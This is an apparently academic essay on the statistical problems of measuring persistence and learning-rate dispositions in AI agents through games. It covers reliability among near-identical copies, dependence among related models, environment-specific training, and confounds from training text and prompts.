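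Prompts can produce large differences in behaviour. If researchers tell a model to stick with its choices in some conditions and switch freely in others, its persistence may rise and fall in both games together. That would show that both games are sensitive to the instruction, but not that the model has a stable level of persistence without one. Researchers also need several runs per prompt, because a single reply mixes the prompt's effect with random variation, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns. Differences between models can remain when the prompt changes. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models ranked similarly across personas on one set of self-report measures, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.85, though the models were answering questionnaires rather than playing games.

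A correlation is hard to interpret when its data points are different kinds of unit. Sohail and colleagues report a correlation of 0.735 between switching and earnings in the inspection game, across eight groups. One group is people, and three language models appear twice, once with each prompt. Asking DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 for a prediction raised both their switching and their earnings, so much of the correlation may reflect the prompt rather than lasting differences between models. With only eight groups, the 95 per cent interval is also wide, from 0.06 to 0.95.

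Training runs that differ only in their random seed use the same developer's recipe, so a correlation among them can't come from one model having had better data. But the runs may hardly differ. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared how closely models' word predictions followed simple statistics of word sequences. In the small models of Pythia, an open family built for research, runs with different seeds differed slightly at the start of training. In another family, a single odd checkpoint from one run caused most of the variation late in training. Runs could still differ more in how they play games.

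Almost any two measures that change steadily during training will correlate across checkpoints, much as shoe size correlates with vocabulary in children. Neighbouring checkpoints also share nearly all their training, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases.

Treating models from different developers as the individuals comes closest to the claims evaluators usually want to make, but these models differ in so many ways at once that a broad response tendency can be mistaken for a trait. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. One component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the questionnaires' median absolute correlation with it was 0.73. Two questionnaires that each correlated 0.73 with this component would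 correlate at about 0.53 with each other through it alone, whatever traits they were meant to measure. The component partly reflects how readily a model attributes inner experiences to itself, and partly how socially desirable its answers are.

### Copies that barely differ

Suppose a game measures persistence on a scale from 0 to 1. People's true values differ with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the measurement noise in one game has a standard deviation of 0.10. The reliability is then

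$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2 + 0.10^2} = \frac{0.0225}{0.0325} \approx 0.69$$

Now suppose the subjects are copies of one AI agent, trained with different seeds, whose true values differ by only 0.02. The game and its noise are the same, but the reliability falls to

$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.10^2} = \frac{0.0004}{0.0104} \approx 0.04$$

If a second game is equally reliable and true persistence in the two games correlates at 0.6, measurement error lowers the observed correlation to 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.41, among people. Among copies it is 0.6 × 0.04, or about 0.02. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation, researchers would need about 45 people or nearly 15,000 copies. Finding no correlation among 100 copies is therefore almost no evidence that persistence in one game is unrelated to persistence in the other.

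The same 100 copies could still provide a precise estimate of their common level of persistence. If their scores average 0.70, the standard error of that average is about 0.01, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.72. Low reliability means only that the scores don't show which copies are more persistent than others. This is an extreme case of the reliability paradox that Hedge and colleagues described in people. Sohail and colleagues' near-identical runs are therefore good evidence of how GPT-5 plays under one prompt, but they are poorly suited to correlational analysis.

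More testing can recover the correlation if the copies really differ. Averaging 56 games per copy would cut the noise to about 0.013 and raise the reliability to 0.69. More games would not help with repeated runs of one set of weights, because those runs have no true differences. Even a reliably measured difference of 0.02 may be too small to matter to anyone using the agent.

### Retesting a system that can be reset

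Nobody could give a person the same game 56 times without changing them. Yet classical test theory, the standard theory of reliability, defines a person's true score as the average over endless independent repetitions of a test. In *Functional Thought Experiments* (2002), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden describe how Lord and Novick, who set out the theory in 1968, dealt with this problem by borrowing a thought experiment from Lazarsfeld. In it, someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washing his brain after each answer. The share of favourable answers estimates his true score.

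Starting a new conversation with a language model removes its memory of earlier answers, so the same test can be repeated afresh. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes such runs as possibly independent draws from one model's output distribution, which are not the same as independent individuals. Evaluators can therefore estimate a model's true score for a given prompt and settings more precisely by adding runs. Lin suggests choosing the precision in advance, for example by repeating a questionnaire until the 95 per cent interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale.

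Retesting an AI agent after a reset tests less than retesting a person, who may have changed since the first session. The reset rules out change in the agent, so agreement between two sets of runs shows how much chance affects the score, but not whether a tendency lasts.

To learn whether the tendency lasts, evaluators have to change something between tests. Lin distinguishes repeated runs from tests with equivalent wordings, other sampling settings and later versions of the model. Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't replace any of these tests or guarantee identical replies. Providers may also update a model without announcing it, and a retest after such an update compares two different subjects under the same name. Lin cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several tasks shifted substantially between the March and June 2023 versions.

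When an agent keeps notes between sessions, evaluators must decide whether the notes are part of the agent. If they delete the notes, they retest the underlying model, whereas if they keep them, they test the model together with its history. In that case, the agent's second session can differ from its first for the same reasons that a person's can. For a policy that is still learning from reward, restoring the saved weights has the same effect as deleting the notes.

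### Why related models are not independent cases

Suppose 20 models come from two developers, ten from each. One developer's models are persistent in both games and the other's are not. Across the 20 models, the correlation between persistence in one game and persistence in the other will be close to 1, but it reflects a single difference between the two developers. Any other trait that separates the two groups of models, such as how politely they write, would correlate with persistence just as strongly.

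Closely related models can be nearly interchangeable. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), results on test questions correlated at about 0.90 among ten fine-tuned variants of one model, and between the variants and the original. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, or of a similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a sample of leading models may contain less variety than the number of developers suggests.

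Models can also be related without sharing weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) computes a fingerprint for each model and compares the fingerprints. The average similarity was 0.166 for unrelated models, 0.276 for models from the same lineage, 0.332 for three fine-tuned models and their originals, and 0.349 for models trained on identical data. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, raised a Llama-based model's similarity to its teacher by 0.10, although the two shared no weights. Models from different developers may also make the same errors. In an exploratory analysis of 46 questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four GPT and Claude models tested got the same six wrong, though flawed questions could also explain that.

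Survey statisticians express the cost of such similarity as an effective sample size. If $n$ cases correlate with one another at $\rho$, their average is only as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged the same software packages, and their judgements correlated at about 0.52. The five were worth about 1.6 independent judges.

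The calculation is slightly different for a correlation between two unrelated measures. In that case, $n$ in the denominator is the size of a family, and $\rho$ is the product of the family resemblances on the two measures. For 50 models in ten families of five, with a resemblance of 0.8 on both measures, the effective number is 50/(1 + 4 × 0.64), or about 14. A confidence interval calculated for 50 models would be much too narrow.

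One remedy is to drop closely related models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac cut a leaderboard of 3,862 models to 591 before looking for common factors. Another is to model shared ancestry, as linguists do for languages that inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) separates the correlation between two grammatical features into parts due to language families and individual languages. Including families made the statistical model fit far better, but the correlation among individual languages was 0.504 with an interval from −0.671 to 0.983, so the data were compatible with almost any relationship.

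Developers often keep the ancestry of their models secret. PhyloLM infers it from the models' outputs, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that the method uses the first characters of a continued text, which from a chat service are mostly the opening of a reply. The developer's name is a crude substitute for ancestry. On Plisiecki and colleagues' main component, where models ranged from −10.3 to 8.1, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3. Researchers therefore need to check how similar related models are on the measure they want to correlate.

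### Differences between agents and processes within one

Suppose researchers deal with all this and find that, among 50 unrelated models, persistence in a bandit task correlates at 0.6 with persistence in calling broken tools. The correlation can't establish that each model contains a persistence mechanism that drives both behaviours.

A variable that explains differences between individuals need not be part of the process inside any one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden illustrate this in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) with Einstein taking an intelligence test. Intelligence may explain why he scores higher than John, but an account of how he continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 would mention perception, memory and insight, not intelligence. Two people with equal scores may also have used different processes. The same caution applies to *A Neuropsychologically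 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), in which one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 language models. That factor describes how the models differ and is not evidence that any of them contains a general-ability component.

Weinberger objected in 2015 that such a variable, if it is a cause at all, must be a cause within each subject. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind these models. On either view, evaluators need within-agent evidence to support a claim about causes within an agent.

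A relationship found across people can reverse within one person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that faster people are often more accurate, but any one person becomes less accurate when hurrying. In the paper's own study, 4,423 young people had to cancel a response when a signal appeared. The links between brain activity and reaction time differed widely depending on whether the researchers compared people or followed each person from trial to trial, and some changed sign.

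The same could be true of persistence. More persistent models might earn more in a reversal task because better training made them both more persistent and quicker to detect a reversal. Instructing any one of those models to persist more could still lower its earnings.

Patterns across individuals sometimes match patterns within one individual over time. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, which rise together both across people and in a growing child. Mistry and colleagues state two conditions for such agreement. Every individual must follow the same statistical model, and that model's properties must stay constant over time. Fresh runs of one unchanged language model meet both conditions, so their average describes that model. Different language models probably don't, because the best-fitting cognitive model differed between them in the inspection game.

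Evidence that two behaviours share a process has to come from changing something inside one agent and seeing whether both behaviours change. Lin requires interventions, such as disabling parts of a model, for claims about mechanisms. If disabling one component made a model quicker to abandon both a losing option and a broken tool without affecting its other abilities, that would be better evidence of a common mechanism than any correlation among 50 models.

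## Agents trained and tested in the same environment

Changing an agent's environment can reveal as much about the agent as changing its internals. This is especially true of agents trained with reinforcement learning, because a parameter fitted in the training environment may describe that environment better than it describes the agent. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that most evaluations of language-model agents trained this way use the same environment for training and testing, often with closely overlapping tasks.

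### How an environment sets a learning rate

Suppose an option's average payout drifts from one trial to the next by a random amount with variance $q$, and each payout is the current average plus random noise with variance $v$. To track the average well, a player must learn fast enough to keep up with the drift but slowly enough not to overreact to the noise.

When the player knows both variances, the best learner for this situation is the Kalman filter. As Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, set it out, the filter updates its estimate in the same way as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but recalculates the learning rate on every trial:

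$$\alpha = \frac{w + q}{w + q + v}$$

Here $w$ is the player's uncertainty after the previous outcome (the variance of its error), and adding $q$ allows for the drift since then. The new outcome reduces the uncertainty to $(1-\alpha)(w+q)$, which works out as $\alpha v$. After enough trials, each outcome removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so $w$ stays at $\alpha v$. Putting that into the formula and writing $s$ for the ratio $q/v$ gives

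$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + s + 1}, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha^2 + s\alpha - s = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 4s} - s}{2}$$

The best steady learning rate is therefore about 0.10 when $s$ is 0.01, 0.27 when it is 0.1, and 0.62 when it is 1. The rate depends only on the ratio of drift to noise, so a noisy game with fast drift can have the same best learning rate as a quiet game with slow drift.

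Suppose two agents both play as well as possible, but one was trained in a game where $s$ is 0.01 and the other in a game where it is 1. Tested where they trained, they have learning rates of 0.10 and 0.62. Any well-trained agent would have ended up with the same rate in the same game, but an evaluator might report that the second agent learns six times as fast as the first. Since $s = \alpha^2/(1-\alpha)$, the evaluator could even use an agent's learning rate to estimate how fast the rewards drift in its game.

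Testing each agent in the other's game would reveal more about the agents. If both can work out how fast the rewards are drifting, each will switch to the learning rate the other used. If training fixed their learning rates, both will play worse. The fast learner's estimates in the slow game would have about 4.4 times the squared error of the best learner's, and the slow learner's estimates in the fast game would have about 3.4 times.

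The formula is exact only when drift and noise follow normal distributions and the player sees the option's payout on every trial. In most bandit tasks, rewards are all or nothing and players see only the outcomes of their own choices. A short game can also give the same agent a higher fitted learning rate than a long one, because a player who starts out knowing nothing should begin with a learning rate near 1 and lower it as outcomes come in. When $s$ is 0.01, the best rate is still 0.13 at the tenth outcome.

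Even in a player who does adapt, a high learning rate could come from overestimating the drift or from underestimating the noise. Piray and Daw argue that researchers may have confused these two causes in psychiatric patients. Several studies reported that patients respond abnormally to changing rewards, but the tasks varied only how fast the rewards changed, not how noisy they were.

### A reversal learned by heart

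Training can also leave an agent with a memorised answer. Suppose a game has 80 trials, and choosing option A is always rewarded on the first 40 and option B on the last 40. After thousands of games, an agent has learned to choose A up to trial 41 and B from trial 42, whatever happens.

In this game, the agent wins 79 of the 80 trials. It loses only on trial 41 and then switches immediately, as a very fast learner would. If both options start with a value of 0.5, the standard learning model predicts every choice after the first almost perfectly, with any learning rate above 0.5 and a high enough inverse temperature.

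The evaluators then move the reversal from trial 40 to trial 60. The agent is unchanged and makes exactly the same 80 choices, but now it leaves A after an unbroken run of wins and stays with B through 19 losses. The same model, with a persistence parameter, now fits best with an inverse temperature of zero and a persistence of about 4.4. These values describe a player that nearly always repeats its last choice and ignores what it earns. With an inverse temperature of zero, the learning rate also cannot be estimated. A real fast learner would have lost once in each version.

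An agent that had memorised a schedule with a switch on trial 41 would be easier to catch, because no learner can respond to a reversal before seeing any sign of it. But evaluators would miss this clue if they averaged the choices over blocks of trials.

Pigeons do something similar. Soares, Pinto and Machado (2023), in *Giving time a chance in the midsession reversal task*, had pigeons peck at a red or a green key for grain. Each session had 80 trials, and the rewarded colour changed after trial 40. After about 20 sessions, one group of six birds switched at around trial 42 on average, as they might if they had noticed the change. Soares and colleagues then doubled the time between trials from 5 to 10 seconds and rewarded every choice, so outcomes gave the birds no reason to switch. Two birds wavered between the colours, but the other four switched at around trial 19. This suggests that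 those four had learned to switch after a certain amount of time, rather than by counting trials or waiting for a loss.

The pigeons' choices depended on recent losses as well as remembered time. When earlier experiments halved the time between trials, a bird relying on time alone should have switched at around trial 80, but the pigeons switched at around trial 50, soon after the first colour stopped being rewarded. Starlings also anticipate the reversal, and *Midsession Reversal Task with Variable Trial Spacings* points out that an animal preparing for the next rule can disregard the current one. People and rhesus macaques usually wait for the first loss before switching.

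### Three readings of the same parameter

A learning rate fitted in the training environment can therefore mean at least three things:

- **A statistic of the environment.** Training tuned the agent to a fixed learning rate that suits how fast rewards change there.
- **A memorised policy.** The agent follows a stored plan, and the fitted value depends on how that plan happens to line up with the rewards.
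- **A general way of adapting.** The agent works out from the outcomes how fast it should learn, and would do so elsewhere.

Only a general way of adapting counts as an adaptive disposition, and most people would take "quick to learn" or "flexible" to mean this. The table shows the results to expect under each reading when evaluators retest the agent or change the game.

| Reading | Same game again | Reversal moved to a later trial | Rewards drift faster |
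|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic of the environment | Same learning rate | Switches after the new reversal | Learning rate stays the same and play gets worse |
| Memorised policy | Same learning rate | Switches at the old time | Choices stay the same and the fitted value is arbitrary |
| General way of adapting | Same learning rate | Switches after the new reversal | Learning rate rises |

All three readings predict the same result when the agent plays the same game again, so more measurements from that game can't show which one is right. Evaluators might fit a learning rate, count how many trials the agent takes to switch after a reversal, and repeat both measurements a week later. If the results agree, the evaluators have only a reliable description of how the agent plays that game.

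Correlations across agents can be misleading, because differences between training environments can produce a high correlation that looks like excellent evidence of a trait. Suppose 50 agents have each trained in a different environment and don't differ in any other way. The best learning rates for these environments have a standard deviation of 0.15. Evaluators measure each agent's learning rate twice in its own environment, with a measurement error of 0.05 each time. The two measures will correlate at $0.15^2/(0.15^2+0.05^2)$, or 0.9, entirely because the environments differ. If all 50 agents had trained in one environment, they would all have the same best learning rate, and the correlation would be about zero.

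### Learning with frozen weights

An agent can have a general way of adapting even if its weights no longer change. It can still learn during a game as long as it carries information from one trial to the next. A recurrent neural network does this by feeding some of its internal activity back into itself at each step.

*RL²* (2016) trained such a network on randomly generated bandit problems, giving it the rewards of its past actions as input. The reward chances differed between problems, so no fixed sequence of choices could do well on all of them. Training slowly built a procedure for finding the better option into the network's weights, and the network's activity during play stored what it had learned about the current problem. On new problems, it did almost as well as human-designed algorithms proven to be near-optimal.

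Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain works in a similar way, with dopamine driving the slow training. In their simulations, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights produced a second learning algorithm, which ran entirely in the network's activity. According to DeepMind, the network could still adapt to new tasks after the researchers froze its weights. When a language model plays, its written record takes the place of the recurrent activity.

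Agents like these have two easily confused learning rates. One sets how much each training update changes the weights. The other describes how much one outcome changes the agent's choices during a game, and it is the only one evaluators can estimate by fitting a model to those choices. For example, *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on games with a learning rate of 0.000005, but that number doesn't show how quickly the trained model responds to a loss.

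The training problems still shape the procedure the agent learns. If rewards drift at the same speed in every problem, a fixed learning rate is all the agent needs once a game is under way, and training doesn't reward an ability to change it. If the speed varies between problems, the agent can earn more by estimating the speed first. Varied training is therefore more likely to produce a general way of adapting, but evaluators would have to test the agent outside its training range to find out how general it is.

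### New levels of old games

Researchers have long tested for memorisation by comparing an agent's scores on its training levels with its scores on new levels of the same game. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found a large difference between these scores and concluded that testing whether an agent has learned a game requires several variations of it.

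*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured how many training levels agents need before they do as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on. It trained nine agents on different numbers of levels from CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The training and test levels came from the same generator, so the gap shows how much the agents' scores depended on the particular levels they trained on.

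*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended this test to 16 games with the Procgen benchmark. Agents usually train on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, and are then tested on levels from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that leading training methods left significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 games. Even shifting colours or positions on the screen can make a trained agent ineffective, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, which summarises work by Togelius and colleagues.

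These experiments measured scores, but the same problem affects fitted parameters. If an agent plays a level from memory, its choices hardly depend on the rewards that follow, so a learning rate fitted to those choices doesn't describe learning.

A small gap in performance between training levels and new ones is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show that an agent adapts in a general way. Levels from one generator tend to have the same reward statistics, so a fixed learning rate tuned to those statistics would work equally well on new levels. Evaluators have to change the statistics to detect a tuned learning rate.

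### Language-model agents in new environments

Xi and colleagues changed the whole environment. They used reinforcement learning to train two small language models in each of five environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (AlfWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). Then they tested every trained model in all five. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

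| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Across both models, training raised scores in the training environment by 15 to 79 points. The average change in the other four environments ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Transfer within an environment was much better. Training the larger model only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

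The largest loss was in WebShop, where the BabyAI-trained model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

One case study shows how easily an effect of training could be mistaken for persistence. In SearchQA, a model trained on household tasks kept repeating nearly identical searches, got the same results each time and failed. A model trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but then made its searches more specific and succeeded. An evaluator who saw only these two games might call the first model stubborn and the second flexible, even though the second was doing what it had learned by training in SearchQA. A fair comparison would need an environment that was new to both models.

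Some tendencies appeared in both old and new environments. Confirmation bias, in which an agent is overconfident and doesn't check its conclusions against feedback, accounted for more than 10 per cent of failures in every setting, so it is more likely to be a disposition than a tendency seen only in training. But another language model, GPT-5-mini, classified the failures, and a share of failures doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs when an agent succeeds.

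Training on many games at once may transfer better. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, another small language model, on 100 game tasks. It improved on new random versions of the games and scored 63 per cent on Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of reasoning problems, which was higher than the scores of the untrained model and of versions trained on mathematics or code. Training on a single game had more mixed effects in *lmgame-Bench*. However, these are all gains in ability, and an agent could get better at new tasks without its persistence or learning rate carrying over to them.

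Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, trained two small Llama models by imitation instead of reward, using about 11,000 samples of stronger models, such as GPT-4o, playing 12 video games. To test the models on new games, they trained them on ten of the games and held out Super Mario and 2048. The larger model's score out of 100 rose from 31.8 to 34.4 in Super Mario and from 0.1 to 3.1 in 2048. Park and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but the Super Mario scores had margins of 7 to 10 points, and the 2048 score was still very poor.

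Imitation creates two further problems for parameter fitting. Park and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in new scenarios of the training games to the models producing valid actions more reliably. Because garbled replies can look like noisy choices, a model that learns the correct format will seem more consistent, even if its preferences haven't changed. The fitted parameters may also partly reflect the habits of the teacher model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o tends to repeat its moves, a model trained on its games probably will too.

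### Specialists at Pokémon

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition in which agents trained on the game outperformed general language models. In one track, agents had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible. The winning agent took 40 minutes. Its developers had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and refined the networks with reinforcement learning. The best entry that relied purely on a language model and its harness took 89 minutes. An average human player took 82 minutes and a top speedrunner took 18.

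Memorising the route is a good way to win a speedrun, because the route is the same in every run and movement is largely predictable. This is fair in a race, but the winning time doesn't show whether the agent can adapt. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) has a mode that explicitly allows this kind of practice, giving an agent 200 iterations to improve on an earlier run to the first badge in Pokémon Blue. The earlier run was by Claude Opus 5, which had taken about four times as long as the human record when playing live.

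The competition's other track consisted of battles. Pokémon teams, opponents and chance events vary between battles, so a stored sequence of moves is of little use. Specialists did best here too. Entrants who built on the organisers' agents, which had trained on millions of battles, took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments. These agents must respond to what happens in a battle, but they may do so in ways that work only in Pokémon.

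Karten and colleagues also compared 16 language models' battling scores with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The rank correlations averaged 0.45 in absolute size and the highest was 0.77, whereas unrelated scores from 16 models would average about 0.2, so the paper exaggerates when it calls battling "nearly orthogonal" to the benchmarks. Still, the two factors that explain 91 per cent of the variance in the benchmarks explain only 27 per cent of the variance in battling. The rest could reflect a disposition, a skill specific to Pokémon or noise.

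Some of the reported failures sound like dispositions. Weaker models "panic" after a small mistake and make it worse, and other models commit too strongly to a plan or swing between goals. Testing the same models on a different game would show whether these descriptions apply to the models more generally or only to how they play Pokémon.

### Surroundings shape people too

A defender of testing agents where they trained could reply that surroundings shape people too, and that a woman's caution is still her own if she learned it in a dangerous neighbourhood. Surroundings can also shape how animals learn. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, rats learned a rule about how food ran out and returned, and this changed how their brains learned from rewards.

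The reply is right that it doesn't matter where a tendency came from. A tendency acquired in training is still the agent's own if it appears in other environments. The BabyAI-trained model's dependence on a list of actions seems to be a real tendency because it also appeared in an online shop.

An agent trained on a bandit task may have played it thousands of times, whereas most people who take the task have never played it before, so its reward schedule can't have shaped them in advance. Such an agent is more like Soares and colleagues' pigeons, which had practised a single reversal for weeks and whose apparent response to it depended largely on timing.

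People can also change their learning rates to suit a new situation. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the same 47 people had an average learning rate of 0.68 when rewards were volatile, close to the optimal value of 0.75, and 0.03 when rewards were stable. Either average alone could reflect only the environment, as could the very different averages in Eckstein and colleagues' three games, but the change between conditions is evidence that people adapt. The same change in an AI agent would be equally good evidence if the agent had not been trained in either condition.

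Another defence is to limit the claim to the training environment. A company that will use an agent only in that environment may not care whether the agent is flexible in general. The claim that an agent "beats the first gym leader in 40 minutes" needs no evidence from other games, and Xi and colleagues' results on easy and hard tasks suggest that a claim about one environment can extend to new tasks within it. This is a reasonable use of same-environment scores as long as the wording is equally narrow. "Quick to learn" is too broad because it implies something about other environments, so a narrower description is needed, such as "switches within one trial when the reversal comes after trial 40".

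Even the narrow claim depends on the environment staying the same. If the reversal is moved to trial 60, the agent that memorised the old reversal point will drop from 79 wins to 61.

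## Training text, prompts and answer formats as other explanations

Textbooks and research papers describe bandit and card-sorting tasks, how people usually play them and which mistakes patients make. A language model trained on these descriptions could reproduce a well-known human effect by continuing the text plausibly, without using the process that the effect is supposed to reveal.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested three models on card sorting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when allowed to reason in writing, made an average of 6.3 perseverative errors in 64 rounds. When told to play someone with poor goal maintenance or poor inhibitory control, it made 12.5 and 12.8 respectively. Hao and colleagues note that the models' mistakes resemble those of patients with damage to the front of the brain, and suggest that the models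 may switch rules in a brain-like way. But the models' training text probably says that such patients keep using old rules, and a healthy actor who had read the same descriptions could give the same performance. Hao and colleagues concede that the models may be reproducing stereotypes.

Bandit tasks raise the same doubt. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) cites evidence that language models, like people, learn more from outcomes that confirm what they expected. The language models may update their estimates unevenly, or they may be imitating text by and about people who do. A learning model fitted to the choices would give unequal learning rates either way.

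### Three criteria and 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber ask when an experiment on an AI agent can be evidence about a specific human psychiatric process. They set three criteria, each adapted from an existing standard for people or animals.

The cause criterion requires evidence that the agent's history changed the agent. Psychiatric manuals distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether it persists after the drug wears off. With an AI agent, researchers can compare it with an otherwise identical copy that lacks the history, then test whether the change persists in a new session.

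Under the alternatives criterion, researchers must rule out every explanation except a process that the AI agent shares with people. Neuropsychologists face a similar task when someone scores low on a memory test, because the score may reflect poor concentration or deliberate failure. One of their checks is a recognition test with two answer choices per question, because it is hard to score far below chance without knowing the right answers.

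The correspondence criterion requires results that fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks later failed to escape escapable ones. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that their actions were useless. Passivity could also be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals suppress once they learn that they have control. Both theories predict the dogs' behaviour, but an experiment by Amat and colleagues supports the second. They silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their shocks. A day later, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control.

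Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar experiment to test why an agent keeps making a response after its reward has become worthless. The agent may have a strong habit, or it may know too little about which response earns which reward. If the cause is habit, only agents with long training should persist, and silencing the pathway from cue to response should stop them. If the cause is poor knowledge, agents with brief training should persist too, and silencing that pathway shouldn't stop them. Nobody has run this experiment yet.

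They then rated 43 published studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | – |

The alternatives criterion did not apply to the remaining study. No study of a machine trained on text had tested and ruled out extrapolation from that text. In 13 studies, the data supported some other explanation, and in 12 of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the prompt's content was enough to produce at least part of the effect. The extrapolation problem did not arise in nine studies, because either their agents had never read text or every condition used the same input.

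These ratings describe gaps in the studies and don't show that the reported states are unreal. Two language models rated the studies, and no human checked the ratings. The models agreed almost completely on how to classify the studies but less well on the alternatives criterion.

### Could someone have predicted the result?

If a reader who knows the literature can predict a result from the experiment's materials, a language model could have produced that result from the same literature. Schulz and Scheuber test for this by using other language models as the readers. At least two models from different developers are given the materials and a description of what the experiment measures. They predict the result for a person who has read the materials and for a model that has read them, under several wordings. Before the test, the researchers decide how close a prediction must be to count as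 a match. None of the forecasting models may come from the tested model's developer, because a copy of the tested model might match it merely by having the same weights.

Schulz and Scheuber tried the test on a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 initially scored in the range for no or low anxiety, then in the high range after reading about a traumatic event such as a car accident. A relaxation text partly reversed the rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all said they didn't know the study, yet they predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a plausible continuation of the text.

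The forecasts were less accurate for individual texts and missed two results. In the original study, a vacuum-cleaner manual also lowered the score, but Schulz and Scheuber didn't see this when they repeated the experiment. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score fell further after relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted, and repeated runs gave the same result. They treat this as a good place to start looking inside the model, not as evidence of anxiety.

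The test could also work for games, because a language model's record of past trials is text that other models can read. Evaluators could show those models the instructions and a record of three losses in a row, and ask them to predict how often the player will switch.

### Telling instead of training

Forecasting doesn't work for a state that training has put into an agent's weights, because there is no text to show the forecasters. Here, Schulz and Scheuber propose using a "told copy", which is the same model before the training, with the training examples or a written account of the training history in its prompt. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained agent, researchers can't distinguish the result from the effect of a description.

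Suppose reward training on a bandit task with rare reversals makes a language model slow to switch options. The comparison would be the same model without that training, told in its prompt that it has played thousands of such games and that reversals were rare. If it is equally slow to switch, the slowness is no evidence that reward training did more than a description can.

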